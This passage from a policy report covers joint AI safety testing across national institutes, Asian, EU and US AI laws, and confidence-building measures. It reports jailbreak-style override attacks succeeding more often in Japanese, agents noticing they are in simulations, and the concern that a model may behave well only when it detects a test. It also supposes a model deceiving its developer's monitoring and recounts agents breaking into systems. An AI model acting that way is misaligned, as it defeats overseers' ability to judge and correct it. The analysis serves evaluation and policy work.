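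None of the three reading scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what a skilled user could get out of the model, and the British score is closer to how the model performs with plain instructions. A security agency worried about hackers needs the first kind of score, while a hospital buying software may need the second. Members have since agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

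### What two institutes have to agree on

Institutes testing a model jointly need to use the same version of it. A developer may update a model between two tests, and a compressed copy of an open-weight model can perform worse than the original. The institutes also need to use the same instructions, limits and temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output.

Testing is more complicated still for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the third exercise, British, Australian and EU testers gave two agents hacking puzzles. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and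 both agents failed it all ten times. An institute with a working connection might have recorded a success. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's.

The number of attempts matters too. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts with a probability of:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Two institutes could test the same agent on the same puzzle and correctly report different results, one that it succeeded in 30% of attempts and the other that it solved the puzzle. Such mixed results are common. On one set of 79 puzzles, each agent solved about half of them in some attempts but not in others. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant figure for security is often the higher one, which counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds.

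Some settings made less difference than the testers expected. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Removing a single tool had no significant effect, because the agents found ways to work without it. Institutes may therefore not have to standardise every setting, but they need short trial runs to learn which ones matter for a particular model.

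### Who marks the answers

Human marking is slow, so testers often use another model as a judge. In the second exercise, Singapore gave two models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, and a third model judged the answers. Reviewers from the participating institutes then checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

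Reviewers at the Japanese institute rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of harmful requests, but the judge accepted 40 of those 81. The institute also found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. An American test in English would have missed most of that weakness, which is probably the best argument for involving allies in testing.

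Japan and Australia also repeated some of Singapore's tests on their own systems, but the summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) gives no figure for how far their results differed.

Agents proved harder to judge. The two judges in the third exercise disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. For example, both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers found that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in 23%. Failing to complete a harmless task also counted against an agent, so the agents did not necessarily do something dangerous in all the remaining cases.

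### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, he made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests for national-security risks, such as AI models helping users carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It also examines foreign models for security flaws.

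Lutnick also told CAISI to protect American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This could complicate joint testing, because if CAISI disputes a partner's unfavourable result, the partner may wonder whether the objection is scientific or commercial.

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its old name. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House had also completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

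CAISI's closest foreign partner is UK AISI, under a memorandum signed in April 2024. In technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025, the United States also promised that CAISI would work more closely with their institutes.

### What partners receive

Network members mostly receive testing methods and test results for models that are already available. In the second and third exercises, Singapore ran most of the language tests and sent the other institutes the models' answers with a marking guide. The three leaders of the first exercise also exchanged code and logs. The network does not appear to have given any member access to an unreleased model.

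Companies give the institutes early access to their models through separate agreements. The American and British institutes used this access to test OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking puzzles, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used a different set of puzzles and found that o1 solved 36% of the beginner-level ones, against 46% for the best comparison model. Because the institutes had not used a common test, a minister who read only the American result would have seen a clear advance in hacking ability, while one who read only the British result would have seen a step back.

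Institutes can also cover more risks by running different tests than by running identical ones. In 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while UK AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found a way for an attacker to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

Allies learn of such a flaw before the public does only if the company and the testing government agree to share it. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, allied governments had no shared test result they could use to question the decision.

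### Can common tests align policy?

Supporters of common testing hope it can bring countries' safety policies closer even where their laws differ. It could settle some disputes about facts. If CAISI and UK AISI had run the same agreed test on the Fable 5 flaw, the British and American governments would at least have known whether they disagreed about the danger or about how to respond to it. Common methods could also save companies money, because several governments could accept one set of results.

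But governments can agree on a score and still disagree on what to do about it, because a shared test doesn't determine the right response. Suppose an agent handles 46% of risky tasks safely. One government might keep it off the market until the figure reaches 90%, another might require a warning, and a third might leave the decision to customers.

National law can affect what counts as a failure. Canadian reviewers in the second exercise objected to a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A model that helps someone republish the poem could therefore be assisting an infringement in Britain but not in Canada.

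Common tests are more useful for dangers that nearly every government wants to prevent, such as help with bank fraud or attacks on power grids. Even for these dangers, the network's guidance does not require governments to act on the results.

### Voluntary access and secrecy

CAISI and UK AISI need companies' consent to test their models, so a developer can limit what the institutes see or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. The EU has legal powers to evaluate models, but most members of the network do not. The June order gave American companies a strong reason to cooperate with CAISI even without such powers, but Japan and South Korea have no comparable leverage over those companies.

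Leading developers recently committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). More than 100 researchers and others then said in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose their methods and the access they had, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Government institutes could ask for the same terms, but a company could refuse.

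Anonymity also limits how the results can be used. The institutes named the two models in the second exercise but did not say which got which score, and they named none in the third. A ministry choosing between the two models cannot tell which one behaved safely twice as often. Anonymity was reasonable while the institutes were still testing their methods, and it probably made publication easier, but it would make little sense in tests meant to guide policy.

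Publishing everything would be a mistake, however, because a detailed account of a successful attack can help attackers, and developers may train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding the most dangerous details and datasets. Members could still share the withheld material with each other if they trust one another's security.

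### Unequal institutes

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. So a small institute may be the first to notice an error but be unable to repeat the test.

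Money explains only part of this, since Canada is rich and CAISI is small. Dividing the work can also be efficient, since Singapore can benefit from Kenyan reviewers' knowledge of Kiswahili without Kenya having to buy computers. Still, Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise. This would also protect the network if a large member lost interest. The third exercise went ahead without the United States because Britain and Singapore could run it, using CAISI's published version of one of the benchmarks.

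### Models that notice a test

Some agents in the third exercise seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. In the English tests, reviewers saw this at least twice with one agent and five times with the other. One agent invented an identity and applied for an American social security number, then added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused a request it believed to be real, so the test may have made it look less safe than it was.

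The opposite error, wrongly judging a model safe, would be more dangerous, since a model could behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Agreement between institutes would not protect against this, because ten institutes using the same unrealistic test could all get the same reassuring result, and their agreement would make it more convincing.

Seah and colleagues recommend using more realistic tasks and tools, and reading an agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. Both help, although a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Institutes could also use a small common test to check that their equipment and scoring agree, then each run different private tests that a model is less likely to recognise. Results from the private tests would be somewhat harder to compare, but a model would have to recognise several unfamiliar tests to deceive all the institutes.

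## Fitting US policy to the AI laws of South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the EU

Even when testing institutes agree on how dangerous a model is, national law determines what its developer has to do. As of December 2026, the EU and South Korea impose binding duties on developers of the most advanced models. Japan and Taiwan have framework laws that mostly give tasks to their governments. US federal policy relies on voluntary agreements, backed by the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

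| | Frontier models covered | Main duties on developers | Highest penalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from attack, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission's AI Office |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send the results to the minister | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
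| Japan | No threshold | Cooperate with government measures | None | AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister |
| Taiwan | No threshold | None specific to frontier models | None | National Science and Technology Council |
| United States (federal) | Classified criteria | Early access and testing, both voluntary | None for declining | Treasury and security agencies, with CAISI for testing |

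### The EU and South Korea

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting.

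The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The duties for frontier models stayed in place.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties were already in force, although the Commission could not yet penalize violations.

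The Korean duties apply only to systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use the most advanced technology, and threaten broad and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights. In September 2025 the ministry said no model yet met the computing threshold, according to asiae.co.kr's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. That has probably changed, but a developer can still argue that its model does not threaten broad and serious harm.

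A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" uses. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy, drinking water, medical devices, loan decisions and school assessment, among others. If a Korean bank used an American model to screen loans, the bank would need a risk plan, a way to explain decisions and human supervision. It would also have to keep the paperwork for five years, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

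The fines are tiny for an AI company, and apply if it fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, does not appoint a required local representative, or disobeys a ministry order. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the ministry can also suspend an unsafe service, which would cost a large developer far more than $20,000. But the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life.

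Korean legislators are still changing their AI act, which gives the US government a chance to influence the details. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, including one that would let the government designate and manage high-risk models (Ahn 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). According to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim 2026), the national AI committee decided in November that ministries should generally amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties rather than add to them.

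### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. It has no fines or approval procedure. Ministries publish more detailed guidelines on risk assessment, which are also voluntary. Japan can still punish harmful uses of AI under its ordinary privacy, copyright and fraud laws.

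Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act followed in January 2026. It sets out principles such as safety, transparency and human autonomy, and requires the digital ministry to develop a way to classify risks. Other ministries are then supposed to write rules for their own sectors. Frontier model developers have almost no new duties for now, but this could change as the ministries write those rules. American officials would find it easier to propose compatible definitions at this stage than to object to finished rules.

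### US federal policy

The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, on voluntary early access to new models. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. It gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, while CAISI's parent agency only advises. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing. CAISI tests models under its own voluntary agreements, which it extended to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

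A presidential memorandum of 5 June covers the government's own use of AI for national security. It directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

Federal policy has become somewhat more demanding since the summer. Trump created an AI task force in late September and signed a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and other companies. The agreement provides for outside auditors and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and unexpected model behaviour. In October the task force warned developers that they could face consequences if they did not report and fix security incidents quickly. On 12 November it recommended that agencies give companies that report incidents themselves at least 12 months' relief from regulatory liability, according to ETNews (2026),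 citing Bloomberg.

Some American states go further. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including breaches of their own published commitments. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The White House opposes such laws, and in December 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules that conflict with federal policy.

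### One American model in five jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with worldwide revenue of $40 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company has no office in Europe or Korea but millions of users in both. The model's training compute is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the Korean one. The table covers the case where the company follows the EU code and the model meets all three Korean conditions.

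| | Before release | At release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, appoint a representative, test and secure the model | Give the AI Office a model report, publish a summary of the training data, mark AI-generated content | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, set up incident monitoring, appoint a representative | Send the risk results to the ministry, tell users, label output | Report within 24 hours, with follow-ups after 7 and 15 days (draft rule) |
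| Japan | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Cooperate with a government inquiry |
| Taiwan | Nothing compulsory | Possible warnings on high-risk uses | No general duty to report |
| United States (federal) | Up to 30 days' early access (voluntary) | No general duty | Report (voluntary) |
| What one document could cover | Test results and security measures | A model report with national annexes | A common first notice |

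The company could write one main report covering the model's test results, safeguards and security measures. The EU's version would probably be the most detailed, so the Korean ministry could accept it with an annex on Korean-language tests and local uses. The company could voluntarily give Japan's institute a copy. The same report, minus the details that could help an attacker, would supply much of what California wants the company to publish.

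Labelling requirements could also overlap. South Korea accepts an invisible, machine-readable watermark for ordinary AI-generated content, and the EU requires machine-readable marks too. In South Korea, only realistic fakes need a label that users can recognise for themselves.

Suppose the model, working as an agent, shuts down a hospital's computers in 2027, and the company finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

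| Recipient | First report due |
|---|---|
| South Korea's science ministry, under its draft rule | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| California | Tuesday, 9 a.m., if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise within 15 days |
| EU AI Office, under the code | Wednesday, 9 a.m., for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or up to 15 days for other serious harm |
| New York | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
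| Japan, Taiwan, US federal government | No general deadline |

An AI agent can affect several countries within a day, though not every authority would have jurisdiction over every incident. A company's legal team might be filling in four forms while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent.

The maximum EU fine for this company is 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is 60,000 times the maximum Korean fine.

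### The American complaint

The US government objects to perceived discrimination as well as the cost of paperwork. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the Korean act relies too much on paperwork and that regulators should set measurable results for AI systems. It also objects to the rule that some foreign companies must appoint a local representative. According to the US Commerce Department's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the rule applies to a foreign company without a Korean office if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users. A large American company could therefore need a representative even if it had few Korean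 customers. But the ministry can already reach Korean companies at their local addresses, and a representative is a fairly small expense for a company of that size.

A stronger complaint concerns companies that adapt someone else's model. In its comments on the ministry's draft rule, BSA (2026), a software lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, points out that fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. Suppose an American developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a Korean company adds 1.5 × 10^25:

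9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26

The Korean company has done only a seventh of the total computing, but it could have to assess risks from the whole training process, including data it has never seen. The American developer would have no duties under this part of the law, because its model was below the threshold. EU guidelines normally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original computing power, and the Korean company adds a sixth. A similar test in Korea would help Korean companies as well as American ones.

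BSA is less convincing on deadlines. It calls the 24-hour report out of step with the EU, but the EU deadlines it cites are for high-risk systems. The EU's code for frontier models requires reports within two days in some cases, and California also requires a report within 24 hours when lives are in danger. BSA wants the clock to start only once a company has confirmed an incident, which would reward slow investigations. Its objection to requiring a full explanation of the cause within 15 days is stronger.

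Many Korean companies also find the law confusing. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency (Cho 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*). Clearer rules would therefore help Korean companies as well as address Washington's concerns.

The partners have good reason to insist on some rules of their own. Their hospitals and banks are harmed if a model fails, and a foreign company's promise to the White House gives them no right to information. In September, for example, OpenAI told Australia that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The Australian government considered the disclosure inadequate and now plans compulsory incident reports, independent assessments and a new regulator (ZDNet Korea (2026)).

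American companies train most of the largest models, so a rule covering all models trained above a set amount of computing power affects them most. That alone does not make the rule discriminatory. The United States can fairly object when two governments require the same test in different formats, or when a rule treats a foreign company worse than a local one that poses the same risk. Its objection is weaker when a partner decides whether AI may grade students or reject loan applications in its own country.

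### The technology deals of 2025

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. All three are non-binding memoranda, so none overrides a partner's AI law.

The promised cooperation on standards between CAISI and the partners' institutes includes work on how to measure what advanced models can do. The Japanese and Korean deals support exporting complete packages of AI hardware, models and software, along with the associated standards. In both deals, the governments also promise to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and on research security, which means protecting laboratories and universities from theft and covert foreign influence. The Korean deal also mentions easing the burdens on technology companies. The British deal puts more emphasis on joint research and computing infrastructure.

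In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. American officials can cite that promise in talks on the AI Basic Act, although a rule that treats all developers alike would be consistent with it.

There is little public evidence that the deals have changed how governments test or regulate AI. The US paused the British deal in December 2025 over unrelated trade disputes, including Britain's digital services tax. The last published joint testing exercise predates all three deals. Officials may have made progress on research security in private, but a company releasing a model in South Korea and Japan still has no common test certificate to use in both countries.

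### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition can mean accepting foreign documents, test results or decisions. Since 2019 American and EU regulators have generally relied on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides which medicines to approve. Under a similar AI agreement, the Korean ministry could accept a CAISI test of a model's hacking abilities without accepting an American judgement that the model was safe enough for Korea.

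In October 2025 CCIA (2025), a lobby group for American technology companies, made a narrower proposal that South Korea treat compliance with equivalent foreign disclosure rules as compliance with its own. This is reasonable where the foreign rule protects users equally well. But the US has no general federal disclosure law for Korea to recognise, so an American company would have to rely on following the EU's rules or California's.

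Safeguards can be weaker in Japanese than in English, so Japan would be unwise to recognize results from tests run only in English. Governments could start with tests of hacking and biological knowledge, where language matters less, and add local-language tests separately.

### A common incident report

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitoring system and makes a catastrophe substantially more likely, but nobody is hurt. California's definition covers this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Korean draft probably would not, because it refers to risks that have materialised or serious harm to public safety. But it also includes violations of "fundamental rights", which under the constitution range from privacy to freedom of occupation.

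A common first notice could be one page that names the model, the time, the suspected harm, the affected countries and a contact person. Each government could ask for more later. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has a classification of AI incidents that other governments could adopt. The G7 updated its voluntary reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the framework at their June summit.

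Liability would be harder to settle. If US agencies follow the task force's advice, a company could report an incident at home without penalty, but EU regulators might then obtain the report and fine the company. Companies would soon report less to US agencies. The governments could agree to use shared reports for emergency response and require a separate investigation before imposing penalties. This would protect companies that report honestly, though they could still be penalized abroad.

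### Data-centre security and release conditions

Shared security standards could reduce the pressure to keep all data within a country's borders. If American, Japanese and Korean auditors checked data centres against the same rules for encryption, staff access and protection of model weights, a Korean ministry might agree to use a data centre in Osaka. The ministry would also need a promise, which no audit can provide, that the US government would not cut off the service. South Korea has its own security certification for cloud services sold to government agencies, and American trade officials have long called it a barrier. Accepting one audit for the requirements that overlap would save both sides money.

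Common release conditions would be the most ambitious step. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. They could agree, for example, that if a model can attack a power grid without expert help, its developer should not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards for a set number of hours. The EU could put that condition into its code, South Korea into its safety rules, and the United States into its voluntary agreements.

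The American part would be weaker because a company could refuse. Allies also cannot easily match classified US criteria. But a published condition would be much better than the unexplained order of June 2026.

### The Atlantic Council commission

An Atlantic Council commission published its proposals for US policy in June 2026. In the chapter on allies, Scott and Pan want the United States to promote the export standards it writes with its partners in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. They also recommend sharing information on AI risks and vulnerabilities in real time, and setting common security rules that include encryption, access controls and audits. Britain and the United States would share the results of their model tests with other countries. The chapter also proposes common standards for sharing data, and AI attachés at important embassies to promote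 American and allied technology.

These ideas would address several of the partners' concerns. Sharing test results would be especially useful to Taiwan, which is outside the testing network, if Washington were willing to include it. But real-time sharing would need tight limits, because a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used models would be valuable to spies. Attachés with a mandate to increase sales might also be poor judges of whether a host country's safety rule was justified.

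The commission's members include executives from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, all of which would gain from easier exports. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) states that its findings do not represent the view of any single member. It also makes some recommendations that would bring new obligations for those companies, including a lasting federal framework that sorts AI by risk and covers transparency and incident reporting. If Congress passed one, South Korea and the EU could compare their own standards with an American legal standard, and a company that met the American standard would have a stronger case for not repeating the same work abroad.

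## What confidence-building measures for advanced AI would consist of

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are usually quicker to arrange than common AI tests and compatible laws, which allies may need years to agree on. CBMs only have to make one state less likely to misread another, and they leave each free to build what it likes. Arms control instead works through agreed limits, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). CBMs are often voluntary, can involve fewer parties than a treaty, and are easier to change or drop, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). That flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but it also lets a government abandon a CBM just when relations get worse.

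### Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet officials sometimes needed half a day to deliver, decode and translate a letter. A leader waiting for an answer could take the silence for a refusal, or respond to an offer that the other side had already changed. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the first "hotline". Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship.

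American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s and sometimes collided. The danger was that a captain would mistake harassment or bad seamanship for the start of an attack. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and required standard signals, but it did not require either navy to give up ships. The two navies also met every year to review recent incidents.

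Advance notice of military exercises addressed the fear that they were a cover for invasion, as Warsaw Pact exercises had been before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments promised 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they extended the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and allowed inspections.

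Troop numbers did not always show how threatening a military exercise would seem to the other side. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Few troops moved, but the exercise appears to have alarmed some Soviet officials. An AI rule based only on the amount of computation used in training could fail in the same way, since a small model connected to a missile battery may be more frightening than a large one that writes advertisements.

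### What rivals fear and what allies fear

Allies need different confidence-building measures from rivals because their officials worry about different things. American and Chinese officials worry that the other side is preparing an attack, or will mistake an accident for one. In their dealings with Washington, Dutch and Korean officials worry instead about a new export rule that stops a factory, or about losing access to a model on a Friday evening, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

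| | Between rivals | Between allies |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Attack, or an accident that looks like one | Surprise, or loss of supply |
| Useful measures | Hotlines, rules for encounters between drones, notice of exercises | Previews of export rules, notice before a model goes offline, promises of continued service |
| Likely failure | One side lies or does not answer | Officials are in a hurry, and nobody calls |
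| Information to withhold | Most details of military models and software flaws | Unrepaired flaws, except from those who have to fix them |

Measures between allies are easier to start because the governments already have embassies, secure telephones and shared intelligence. But they can put the sender at a greater disadvantage. A hotline call doesn't weaken the caller's military, whereas two months' notice of a chip export rule gives Chinese buyers two months to stockpile.

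### The measures proposed in 2023

Shoker and colleagues' paper is based on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants came from universities, think tanks and companies including Anthropic and Microsoft. Their main list of measures was for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

| Measure | Who sends what to whom | How the recipient could check it | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
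|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | One government sends another an explanation or a question | Compare it with intelligence and later events | General military hotlines |
| Incident sharing | A developer or ministry sends a report to governments or other developers | Compare it with the victim's computer logs | Reporting duties in the EU and California |
| System card | A developer publishes a model's test results and limits | Repeat the tests, given access to the same model | Routine at the leading American companies |
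| Content provenance | A ministry or company attaches a record of origin to an image or video | Verify the digital signature | An industry standard, and marking rules in the EU and South Korea |
| Joint red-teaming and exercises | Participants show each other weaknesses and planned responses | Watch the others work | Joint tests by the national institutes, and NATO cyber exercises |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | A developer or institute sends test questions and marking guides to another | Run them on its own model | Limited sharing among the institutes |

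**Hotlines.** When AI is involved in a crisis, the caller may also have to explain whether a person or a machine made the decision. Shoker and colleagues illustrate this with the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew relied on the first reading. Nobody in Tehran could have known whether the cause was a software error, a human error or a deliberate attack.

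A hotline call reveals little beyond what the caller chooses to say, and it can use existing equipment. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled their nuclear notifications. Getting the other side to answer is harder. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. Some researchers thought that Chinese officers saw such calls as a way of making risky American behaviour seem normal. Another pointed out that an officer might not want to bring bad news to political leaders.

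Through **incident sharing**, AI companies would report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, as airlines and hospitals do. The reports could show how a model failed, what it had access to and how long its developer took to notice. Companies will be reluctant to share that with competitors, so the workshop suggested removing names or sending reports through a trusted third party. Incident sharing could also be modelled on the computer emergency response teams that countries already use for cyberattacks.

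Participants did not settle what counts as an incident. The term could cover events as different as a model unexpectedly designing a toxin in a laboratory test and a criminal using an ordinary model to send a million fraudulent emails. The first would mainly concern other developers, while police and banks would need to hear about the second. Public databases of AI incidents existed in 2023, but they mostly collected press reports, so they missed incidents that journalists had not reported.

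**System cards.** A system card describes what a developer designed a model to do, where it fails and what testers found. It lets outsiders learn about a model without receiving its weights, but they often can't reproduce the results because the developer may have tested a version that it never released. This is a bigger problem for military models, because their owners may want to exaggerate or hide what the models can do. Shoker and colleagues want military cards to cover the risk of operators trusting a system too much. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, and experts disagreed about whether it was one. A system card for the drone might have narrowed the disagreement if people had believed it.

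**Content provenance.** In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. If Ukraine's government had cryptographically signed all its real videos, broadcasters could have seen at once that this one had no valid signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits. These records can show which program made an image and who edited it, and some governments will not want to disclose that much.

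Watermarks are embedded in the content itself, for example as an unusual pattern of words. They are weaker than signatures. Paraphrasing a text or compressing an image can remove them, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that content is genuine, and a forger can add one to a genuine video to discredit it. Governments would get more from signing their own statements than from trying to mark every fake, and they can start signing without anyone else's agreement. Some may prefer not to, since states often like operations that nobody can trace.

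**Joint red-teaming and exercises.** Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis. Locked Shields, run by NATO's cyber centre, includes some of both and attracted more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Participants learn how others make decisions, but they may hide their best methods or act differently than they would in reality. Allies could rehearse the sudden loss of a model used in hospitals. Rivals could begin with retired officials and scholars, who can talk through an imagined accident without committing their governments.

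**Datasets and evaluations.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can share collections of such requests with the right responses. This mostly helps small companies that cannot hire chemists and biologists to write their own. Recipients can check the material by using it. But sharing it reveals which questions the sender considers dangerous, and a good list of questions about nerve agents would help someone planning a poisoning learn what to study. American export law also restricts some of this information, so many developers leave the restricted information out of their tests.

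### Military AI

The American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, quoted by Shoker and colleagues, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would cover uncrewed aircraft and ships in particular.

Under such an agreement, if an American and a Chinese naval drone collided in the South China Sea, both drones might already have been signalling that they had no crew, and both navies would have known the minimum distance to keep. The American navy would then report within hours whether an operator had ordered its drone's last manoeuvre, and each side could compare the report with its own radar recordings. A government could ram a ship on purpose and blame the software, so the agreement should hold the drone's owner responsible for the damage whether or not the collision was deliberate.

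The United States has concentrated on a broader statement of good practice, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced in February 2023 and revised that November. Endorsing states say they will test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of high-risk uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

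The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections or incident reports, so a rival learns little from it about any particular weapon. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this. A separate series of international summits has produced similar statements. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

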